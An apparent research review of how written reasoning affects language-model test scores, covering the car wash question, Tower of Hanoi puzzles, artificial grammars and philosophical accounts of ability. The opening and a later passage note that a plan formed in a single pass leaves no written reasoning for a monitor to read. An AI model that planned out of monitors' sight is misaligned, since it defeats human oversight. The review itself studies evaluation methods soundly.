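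A score "without reasoning" for one of these models is therefore usually a score at the lowest effort setting, or on the questions the model happened to answer without thinking. The low-effort score is useful to customers because it measures what the cheapest setting delivers. But it doesn't measure whether the model could work out a harmful plan without writing anything a monitor could read. Testing that requires forcing the strongest models to answer without reasoning. Their developers can still do this because they control how each reply begins, but outsiders must rely on the developers' results or on flagships such as Qwen4-Max, whose interface still lets testers switch thinking off and write the start of the reply.

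Ariel and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a gain from reasoning state how they obtained the direct answers and what share of them were long. Calculating that share requires only the lengths of the replies, and on mathematics a sample of 50 questions was enough to estimate it well.

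## The car wash question: hasty default or badly framed test?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). Multiplying long numbers and linking facts require several steps that depend on one another, but the car wash question requires only the inference that the car must be at the car wash. The fixed depth of a single pass is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failures.

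### A test of 53 models

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field for its reasoning. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that only 11 chose "drive" on a single attempt. Opper then asked each model ten more times:

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
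|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model |

Opper had a commercial interest in the result, since Wunderlich recommends the company's tools for supplying models with context. But Opper published the answers, and independent researchers have found the same failure.

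Some of the first results were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" when tested once, with an argument about the energy it takes to produce a walker's food, and then chose "walk" ten times in a row. Ten runs can still mislead, because a model that chose "drive" a fifth of the time would never choose it in about 11% of ten-run tests.

Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. The participants had two buttons and couldn't explain their choice, so the other 28.5% may have misread the question, answered carelessly or interpreted it differently.

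### Thinking on and off

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, offered a version of the default reading in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, saying that the models that failed were typically small or had thinking switched off. Opper's test includes one good comparison, between two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The version that reasons before replying was right in eight of ten runs, and the other was never right.

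Default settings may also explain why GPT-5 was right seven times while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 always failed. Opper kept each provider's defaults, and OpenAI turns reasoning on by default in GPT-5 but off in the two later models. In Opper's single-attempt test, GPT-5 took 5.7 seconds and the two later models took about two seconds each.

Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a similar question in consumer apps, with the car wash 100 feet away. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 was the only GPT model that still did. But the four answers given with thinking off were identical word for word, which suggests that one system produced them all, whichever model was selected. If so, most of these comparisons are between two different systems, not between the same model with thinking on and off.

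Jo's experiment does keep the model the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question in its own words 20 times with each of several prompts, and the distance was always 100 metres.

| What the prompt added to the question | Replies that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role, plus details of the user's car and where it was parked | 30% |
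| The role, plus four steps to follow | 85% |
| The role, the car's details and the four steps | 95% |

The steps, which Jo borrowed from job interview advice, were to state the situation, task, action and result. They contain no information about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. When the prompt included only the role and the steps, all 17 correct replies described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it in terms of the person.

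This supports the default reading, except that Sonnet 4.5 did write reasons by default but left out the step that mattered. It could write up to 512 tokens in every condition, and it explained its wrong answers too. About 70% of those answers treated the question as one about distance.

### Was the question fair?

Opper's forced choice prevented models from asking where the car was. This restriction can't be the main cause of the failures, since the chatbots in the original post and Sonnet 4.5 in Jo's test were free to ask but still recommended walking.

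A more serious objection is that the question is ambiguous. It doesn't say where the car is, and people rarely ask a question when the answer is obvious. On this view, a cooperative listener might assume that walking is a real option, perhaps because the car is already at the car wash, and reasonably answer "walk".

Ambiguity about where the car is probably isn't the main reason models get the question wrong. In Jo's results, 70% of the replies still failed to recommend driving when the prompt stated that the car was in the user's driveway. The reasons the models gave to Opper don't fit this explanation well either, since nearly all the wrong answers cite the short distance, fuel or the trouble of parking. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to assuming the car was somewhere else when it mentioned having to wait for or pick up the car. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive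 the car into the car wash, but still chose "walk".

Some evidence suggests that the question is a poor test item. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of similar questions and had five people judge each one. They dropped 15 candidates that failed this check twice, including, judging by its label, the car wash question. It may have failed because the raters disagreed, because its wording seemed unnatural, or because of problems with a matching question in which the car wasn't needed.

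The order of the two fields in Opper's form could matter more. If a model writes its answer first, the reasoning that follows can't help it, just as LaMDA gained nothing from reasoning placed after its answer. Sonnet 4.5's remark about driving into the car wash would then have come too late to change its answer. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* describes the usual expectation that order should matter little for models that reason before replying, while other models might do better with the reasoning field first. Opper's records list the answer first, but the models may not have written it first, because software can rearrange fields when it saves them.

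### Models that reason and still say "walk"

Wunderlich concludes that the correct answer was not accessible to the 33 models that scored zero. Jo got one of those models, Sonnet 4.5, to answer correctly 85% of the time without giving it any new facts. Whenever the model failed, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Sonnet 4.5 then corrected itself in 95% of the trials that had begun with the bare question. This follow-up nearly gives away the answer, but a model that didn't know how a car wash works could hardly have used the hint.

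Other models failed even after reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking was right in only two of Opper's ten runs. In Horrocks's tests, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus recommended walking whether thinking was on or off, although a smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters was right in both modes. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the correct answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk", so its failure can't have come from missing knowledge or too little room to reason. By May it was answering correctly.

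Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied such failures with 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each included unnecessary numbers that made it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with the request 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. The researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed them, so these scores are a poor guide to everyday performance.

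GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied anyway in 44.0% of cases, and noticed it and declined in 27.1%. The researchers also report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but that figure leaves out the cases in which it declined. They then took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the replies identified the problem. That high rate is less surprising given that the models had already noticed the problem the first time, and it doesn't show what they knew in the cases where they never mentioned it.

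Correct answers can mislead too, because a model may choose "drive" simply because it favours driving. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop. They forced seven models with published weights to answer at once, at distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and calculated

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word. A positive score means that it prefers walking. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee, only from a lower starting point.

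| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First tested distance at which it prefers driving: coffee | The same: car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, gave the right answer at every distance, but it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. In Opper's test the same model chose "drive" only once in ten runs, so its answer also seems to depend on the format. All these scores come from forced direct answers, so they don't measure how the models would weigh distance if they could reason first.

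A correct answer to the original question is now weak evidence about a new model, because some models get help from publicity about the question. In one poll on Opper's site, Perplexity's Sonar Pro supported its answer by citing descriptions of the car wash test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, overstated the problem when she said that the example no longer works because models have learned it. After her comment, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled 35 models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 22 still chose "walk" while 12 chose "drive".

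New questions of the same kind are more informative. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ by a few words, such as moving a couch or a lamp, so that a hidden requirement applies in only one of them. They tested ten models, in versions available in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 practically always respected the requirement when it applied, but acted as if it applied in 18% of the cases where it didn't. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. They got 73% of those questions right, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

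These results fit a narrow version of the view that models fail the question because they lack an ability. Many models can state that the car has to be at the car wash, and many can act on that fact when something draws their attention to it, but they don't reliably check for such requirements. It is reasonable to call this a missing ability if the ability is giving sound practical advice without help.

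### Systems that decide how much to think

Users don't always choose whether a model thinks. In some products, software routes each question to a faster or slower model or setting, and some models adjust their own thinking to the question. The car wash question is a hard case for both methods because it looks easy, and a system that thinks longer only when a question looks difficult will tend to answer it at once.

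Horrocks tested three systems of this kind. Claude's adaptive mode answered correctly with all three models tested. Grok 4.3's Auto mode, the default in its app, thought for two seconds and recommended walking. Its Fast mode thought for four seconds and its Expert mode for 23, and both recommended driving. Horrocks attributes the error to Auto mode's choice of how long to think. But each result comes from one question in a fresh chat, according to the methodology published as *The Carwash Test*, and a model whose answers vary could produce the same pattern by chance. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in its Auto, Thinking and Fast modes, so the automatic choice made no difference.

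A model trained to think before every reply may still skip the thinking. In its usage notes for R1, DeepSeek warned that the model sometimes left its thinking part empty, which could hurt its performance. To make sure the model reasoned, DeepSeek advised developers to begin every reply with the marker that opens the thinking part, the same technique that is used to force direct answers. Testers who ignored this advice may have counted some direct answers as reasoned ones, which would make reasoning look less useful than it is.

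### Formats that put the answer first

A prompt can also bring back the wrong answer by asking for the conclusion too early. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the four-step prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off, and the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same steps inside the prompt used by an interview-coaching product, which is more than 60 lines long. The model was then right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

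Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion before working through the steps. In one reply from a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the steps, wrote that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The main results fit this explanation less well than that reply does. If the model had reasoned correctly but too late, its replies should often have mentioned that the car was needed, but none of the 20 replies with the first profile did. The long prompt also gave the model a job candidate's role and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, either of which could have kept it from writing out the useful step.

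Li and colleagues found that telling four models to think step by step hardly changed how well they distinguished between the paired questions. This is weaker evidence against the default reading than it seems, because the models had to put their answer in the first line of the reply, so any visible steps came after it. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B can reason before they reply, but they do so even without the instruction.

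The same problem can arise when software needs a reply in JSON, a format that stores data in named fields. Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that strict formats made models worse at reasoning tasks, by 10% to 30% according to Jo's summary. On one task, GPT-3.5 always put the answer field before the reasoning field when it had to produce JSON, so it in effect answered without reasoning first. The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, objected in a reply called *Say What You Mean* that the prompts had differed between the conditions. It reported that structured output did slightly better than free text when the prompts matched. The two results are compatible if the harm comes from formats that leave no room for reasoning before the answer.

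Asking a model to reason can also break the format of its answer. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 models on descriptions of household scenes. On questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint, a chain-of-thought prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. On another task, the models had to describe the scene as a graph in strict JSON, and the same kind of prompt disrupted the format for most of the models with published weights. A strict scorer rejects a badly formatted reply even if it names every object correctly, so adding reasoning can lower a score without making the answers worse.

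## The Tower of Hanoi and artificial grammars: when reasoning does not raise the score

Some models reasoned about the car wash and still recommended walking, so reasoning in writing doesn't guarantee a right answer. As puzzles get longer, models that reason at length eventually fail just as completely as models that don't. When judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden rule, models have done worse if they reasoned than if they answered immediately.

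### Four puzzles, with thinking on and off

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

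To move three discs, the player moves the upper two to the middle peg (three moves), then the largest to the third peg, then the other two on top of it (three more moves). The same method works for any number of discs. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap ends of a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

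The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. They also compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, which has the same underlying network but not R1's training in reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

Models without thinking did as well as or better than those with thinking on the easiest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but every model scored zero on the hardest ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

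With one to four discs, Claude's thinking text often contained a correct solution early on, followed by wrong ones. With five to seven, later attempts were slightly better than early ones, and with eight or more, almost all were wrong. As the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

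A model with thinking turned off still writes out steps in this test, because the answer is itself a long list of moves. The result on easy puzzles therefore compares a little writing with a lot of writing, as did the experiment in which Ma and colleagues had models skip their thinking.

### How long is the answer?

Critics soon objected that the longest solutions would not fit into a reply. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens.

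| Discs | Moves | Tokens to write the list once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 discs but not 13. The prompt also told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. A model that wrote the list once there and once in its answer would run out of room at 12 discs. At 15, no model could have written the full solution, so a score of zero shows only that the limit was too low. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

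The token limit can't explain the failures with eight discs. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and the AI critic Gary Marcus uses the same point to answer the objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move in an eight-disc attempt typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the reply could have run out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports another test with up to eight discs, in which no reply reached the 30,000-token limit.

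A model can also give up before it runs out of tokens. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, repeated part of the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. This would explain why the thinking got shorter. Apple's scoring would count such a reply as a failed attempt at the puzzle, because it contains a list in the requested format.

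Chan thinks a model shows good judgment when it avoids writing out a thousand tedious moves by hand. That is a fair point about the model's usefulness, though a user who needed the list would still not have it. Chan also observed this behavior only with nine or more discs, so it does not explain the failures at seven and eight.

### Impossible crossings and answers in code

River Crossing had a worse flaw. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original study included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped them too. They argue that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings.

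Not every reasoning model of the time failed in this way. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossing puzzles. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, for which the puzzle is solvable with up to three pairs, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest case was five pairs and a three-person boat, which has very few solutions. A larger boat allows so many more solutions that 100 pairs can be easier to get across than five.

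Another objection concerns the form of the answer. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, rather than write out the solution. The models were nearly always right and used under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Marcus replies that a model might retrieve such a program from the web. He compares the test to a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

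The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is weak evidence that a model could have invented the method, but much better evidence that the model didn't fail for lack of it. Similarly, when Shojaee and colleagues put the Hanoi algorithm into the prompt, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. The models apparently had trouble carrying out the procedure, whether or not they could have found it themselves.

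The same experiment on Checker Jumping is harder to interpret. The algorithm in the prompt was to try possible moves and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

Lawsen's comment needs some care as a source because Claude Opus wrote most of it and, according to the AI news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. But anyone can check the token arithmetic, and mathematicians had independently proved that the larger crossings are impossible.

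### Small errors over hundreds of moves

Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. It then solves a puzzle with n discs in the minimum 2ⁿ − 1 moves with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. At 99% accuracy per move, that is 73% for five discs, 8% for eight and practically zero for ten. A model could therefore appear to master small puzzles but fail at larger ones, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

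Shojaee and colleagues tested whether such errors come from the random choice that software makes among likely tokens. When they made R1 always pick the most likely token, its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier than before. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but the network's own calculations could still be at fault, since errors in them can make a wrong token the most likely one.

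Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied errors of that kind in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave each model a rule for choosing which disc to move at every step. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1, whose position from the right identifies the disc. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. They also relabelled the ten discs at random to make memorised solutions useless, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew for R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

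They propose that attention picks up a little irrelevant information at each position, and that these small errors add up until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Accuracy falls steeply even though nothing special happens at any particular length, so a sudden collapse is poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. The formula fits the Hanoi results and most of the other tasks tested well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit also doesn't prove that attention causes the errors.

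Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still failed consistently with about eight discs or more. They concluded that output length was not the whole problem. But a single wrong move still ruined the attempt, so errors could still build up although each reply was shorter.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, added a way to correct them. Their system makes a fresh request for each move, showing the model only what that move requires, and repeats the request until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the vote is right with probability

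1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99% and k at 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Small models without reasoning were good enough. The difficulty therefore lay in staying reliable over many moves, since the models could easily make single moves. Because the researchers had decided in advance how to divide the task and a separate program counted the votes, the result doesn't show that any of these models could write the whole solution in one reply.

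Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition fails at some positions in Checker Jumping, even when the prompt includes the best strategy. The models made almost no errors at most positions but were wrong more than half the time at a few. With a separate request for each move and voting on the answers, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of attempts with 16 checkers of each colour but in none with 15. The larger puzzle takes more moves, so a limit on length would not explain this result, but one difficult position in the smaller puzzle would. Different models had trouble with different positions.

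Pushkin and Abbé then had the models work out eight moves at a time from several neighbouring positions, and compared the predictions whenever there was disagreement over a single move. With this method, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time with 15 and 16 checkers of each colour, and 80% of the time with 17, which takes 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four, which takes 24 moves. The comparison isn't fair to those older models, which had to find a strategy and got no such help with checking. GPT-5.2 is itself several generations behind the current flagships and ran at low reasoning effort, so its remaining failures are weak evidence about them.

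Soon after Apple's paper appeared, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts this result with the paper's claim of a collapse. The two results are easier to reconcile if the puzzles mainly measure accuracy over hundreds of routine steps, because an olympiad proof requires much better ideas but far fewer steps.

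### Strings from a hidden grammar

On the hardest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, every score was zero with or without reasoning. On artificial grammars, models that do well without reasoning can do much worse when they reason.

An artificial grammar is a made-up rule for building strings of letters, usually a finite automaton. A simple one might require a T, then any number of Ss, then an X, and finally either S or VV. TSSXS and TXVV follow this rule, while TSXV breaks it. In experiments that the psychologist Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, people memorised strings from such a grammar without being told that there was a rule. They could then judge whether new strings followed the rule better than chance, although they could hardly explain how.

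Reber later found that people did worse when he told them to look for the rule. A common explanation is that the examples contain many small regularities, such as pairs of letters that often occur together. All of these together can make a string feel familiar. Someone who tries to put the rule into words will notice only a few of them and may settle on the wrong rule.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave language models the same kind of task. The prompt listed strings from a grammar, and the model had to say whether a new string belonged with them. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by about 23 percentage points when it reasoned before answering. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o's direct answers. The 23-point drop is better evidence about the effect of reasoning because both scores come from GPT-4o. The 36.3-point gap is quoted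 most often, but it compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of it.

GPT-4o often sorted the strings correctly from the examples it had when it answered directly, so a lack of ability can't explain why it did worse after writing. The theorems on expressive power don't predict the loss either, since a suitable network could write any text, ignore it, and answer as before. The harm must come from what the model writes and how it uses that text. If GPT-4o writes that every string has to end in S, it processes that sentence along with the examples in each later pass, and may follow the false rule instead of the examples.

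*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gives a more general version of this explanation. It argues that extra reasoning adds noise when the reasoner can't tell which of its inferences are well founded, so committing early is better. It cites earlier work in which extra steps made models worse at planning tasks when they couldn't check their plans. The argument fits artificial grammars, where a few examples are compatible with many rules, but it comes from a theory of decision-making, not from a test on these grammars.

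Liu and colleagues found similar harm on two other tasks. The first was recognising faces, which people do worse after describing the face in words. The models that could process images also did worse when they reasoned. The second was learning labels for a list of vehicles, where the obvious rule had exceptions. GPT-4o needed more than four times as many passes through the list when it reasoned, apparently because it kept returning to a general rule when it could have learned each label separately.

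### Where the human parallel fails

The researchers chose six tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse. On the other three, reasoning had mixed effects on models. In one, people are worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other after explaining how both could be true. Reasoning often helped models here, partly because their direct answers were poor. In another, people judge how far they can tilt a glass before the water spills. They do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, but a language model has no experience of tilting a glass. The last task was to choose between apartments described by long lists of features. A person may lose track of the features while deliberating, but a model has the full list in its prompt.

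The reasons deliberation hurts people's performance vary by task, and only some of them apply to models. Human results can therefore help identify tasks worth testing, but the models still have to be tested on them.

Later studies have found more tasks on which reasoning can do harm. According to *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark of common-sense questions, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intended, but on some questions about everyday physics it led the model from a right first answer to a wrong one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that could run code but instead did a calculation in its reasoning and confidently gave the wrong result. Without thinking, it ran the code and got the answer right.

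Studies that compare long and short reasoning are often less conclusive. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers on difficult benchmarks used 225% more tokens than right ones. Hard questions probably cause both the extra tokens and the errors, so this doesn't show that writing less would have helped. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also finds that longer reasoning goes with failure, here on questions about what story characters believe. It then shows that limiting the thinking tokens reduces the problem. This is much stronger evidence of harm, because the limit changes the length of the reasoning while the questions stay the same.

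The harm may also depend on the model. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. Work reviewed in *The Deterministic Horizon* found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. A drop measured on GPT-4o in 2024 may therefore differ in size, or not occur at all, in a model from 2026.

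### Three readings of a failure after reasoning

A wrong answer after pages of reasoning has the same three possible explanations as a wrong instant answer, even though the model has had a chance to work the problem out. The test made success impossible with 15 discs and with six pairs in a three-person boat, so the set-up explains those failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dismissed a nine-disc puzzle as too long because its default was to avoid the work, so its reply doesn't show whether it would have succeeded if it had tried.

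Inability best explains the eight-disc failures, if it means only that the tested models could not reliably write 255 correct moves in one reply. The failures do not show that the models could not reason or did not understand the puzzle, because a model that gets 99 of every 100 moves right would usually fail this test too.

On the artificial grammars, a model's reasoned answers understate what it can do. Testers who assume that more reasoning always brings out more ability would have scored GPT-4o about 23 points too low. They could discover the mistake only by also asking for direct answers, and they often can't make that comparison on the newest flagship models, where outsiders can no longer turn thinking off.

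## What the cases imply about ability

People can accept every score in the eight cases and still disagree about what the models can do. For example, Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems when it answered immediately and 91% when it reasoned in writing, but these scores don't determine whether it "can" solve the problems it got right only in writing. In most of the cases, though, a further test showed why the model had failed. The Tower of Hanoi and the artificial grammars have separate rows below because reasoning didn't prevent models from failing on the Tower of Hanoi and made them do worse on the artificial grammars.

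| Case | What turned failure into success | Reading that fits best | Evidence that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems in 2022 | Worked examples, or "Let's think step by step" | Default, plus inability to get the answer without the steps | The added sentence contains nothing about the problem, and reasoning placed after the answer didn't help |
| Long lists of shuffles | About one written step per shuffle | Inability in a single pass, once the list is long enough | Theorems, if the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
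| Long multiplication | Written working, or different training | Inability of a particular trained model | One network design got 1% or 95% of five-digit products right, depending on its training |
| Two linked facts | Writing down the bridge, or a newer model | Inability in a single pass, for some facts and some models | Models knew both invented facts but combined them no better than chance |
| Filler text | A count to 300, or a repeated question | Inability, with a limit that depends on the set-up | Swapping the activity above the dots pushed the model towards the other question's answer |
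| Models told not to reason | Working that the model wrote anyway | Set-up | The instruction lowered accuracy only in models that followed it |
| The car wash | Four general steps to follow | Default | Correct replies rose from 0% to 85% without any new facts about cars |
| The Tower of Hanoi | Separate requests and a vote on each move | Set-up at 13 discs or more, unreliability at eight | The longest solutions didn't fit in a reply, but the eight-disc errors came early |
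| Artificial grammars | Answering at once | Set-up, with reasoning as the obstacle | GPT-4o scored 23 points higher without reasoning |

Written steps led to right answers in each of the first four rows, even though the failures had different causes, so the improvement alone can't show why a model failed. Researchers identified the causes by putting the reasoning after the answer, training the same network in another way, or inventing facts that no model could have memorised.

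In several cases, the model can be described as unable to do the task, but only in a single pass, with its current weights, or for facts it learned in a particular way. We can say that a model can't do the task, without any such restriction, only where writing didn't help either. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM wrote illogical reasoning steps even after eight examples, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models couldn't name a person from an attribute whatever the prompt.

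### Mental arithmetic, and pencil and paper

Some people can multiply 3,746 by 2,859 on paper but not in their heads. Most of us would still say that they can multiply long numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. Similarly, people without paper keep their general ability to multiply long numbers but temporarily lack the specific one.

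If forcing a model to answer directly is like taking away a person's paper, it removes the opportunity to use a general ability but leaves the ability itself intact. Someone who fails to multiply without paper may still be able to multiply, but the failure can be strong evidence that she can't multiply in her head. She may lack even the general ability to do that, since trying in another room or on another day wouldn't help. Much of the disagreement about language models comes from using the same verb for both acts.

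Philosophers also separate narrow abilities, which depend only on what someone is like inside, from wide ones, which also depend on their surroundings. Two physically identical people have the same narrow abilities even if only one has paper. It is less clear what counts as inside a language model. The model produces the text itself, whereas a person is given the paper, but the text leaves the network and comes back as input.

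### Counting only a single pass

On the strictest view, a model's abilities are only what its weights can do in a single pass, and anything it achieves by writing belongs to a larger system made up of the network and its text. A good argument for this view is that the weights stay the same from test to test, while the text varies with the prompt and the random choice of tokens. The view also draws attention to single-pass abilities, which matter for oversight because a plan formed in a single pass leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

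A single pass yields only one token. Taken literally, then, the view that a model's ability is what it can do in a single pass implies that no language model can write a sentence, or give the product of 3,746 and 2,859 if 10,709,814 takes more than one token. Defenders of the view could allow the tokens of the answer and no others, but a long answer would then give the model more passes than a short one. The order in which the model writes the digits also matters, as Shen and colleagues found when they had a network write products backwards. In the Tower of Hanoi, the answer is a list of moves that is also the working, so allowing one allows the other.

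Text before the answer causes the same difficulty, since its length is a condition of the test rather than a property of the model's weights. Even a count to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score.

One could define a model narrowly without taking this view of its abilities. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the function that takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. They treat everything else, including the prompt and the software that picks tokens, as background conditions. But on their account, the model's abilities depend on what happens under the best of those conditions, which may include a long chain of thought.

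### Writing as the way a model computes

The opposite view is that writing is how such a model computes, so a test that forbids writing measures a different process. The network's design supports this view, since only the text carries results from late layers back to early ones. Developers also train reasoning models to use thousands of tokens, so answering instantly is very different from what they were trained to do.

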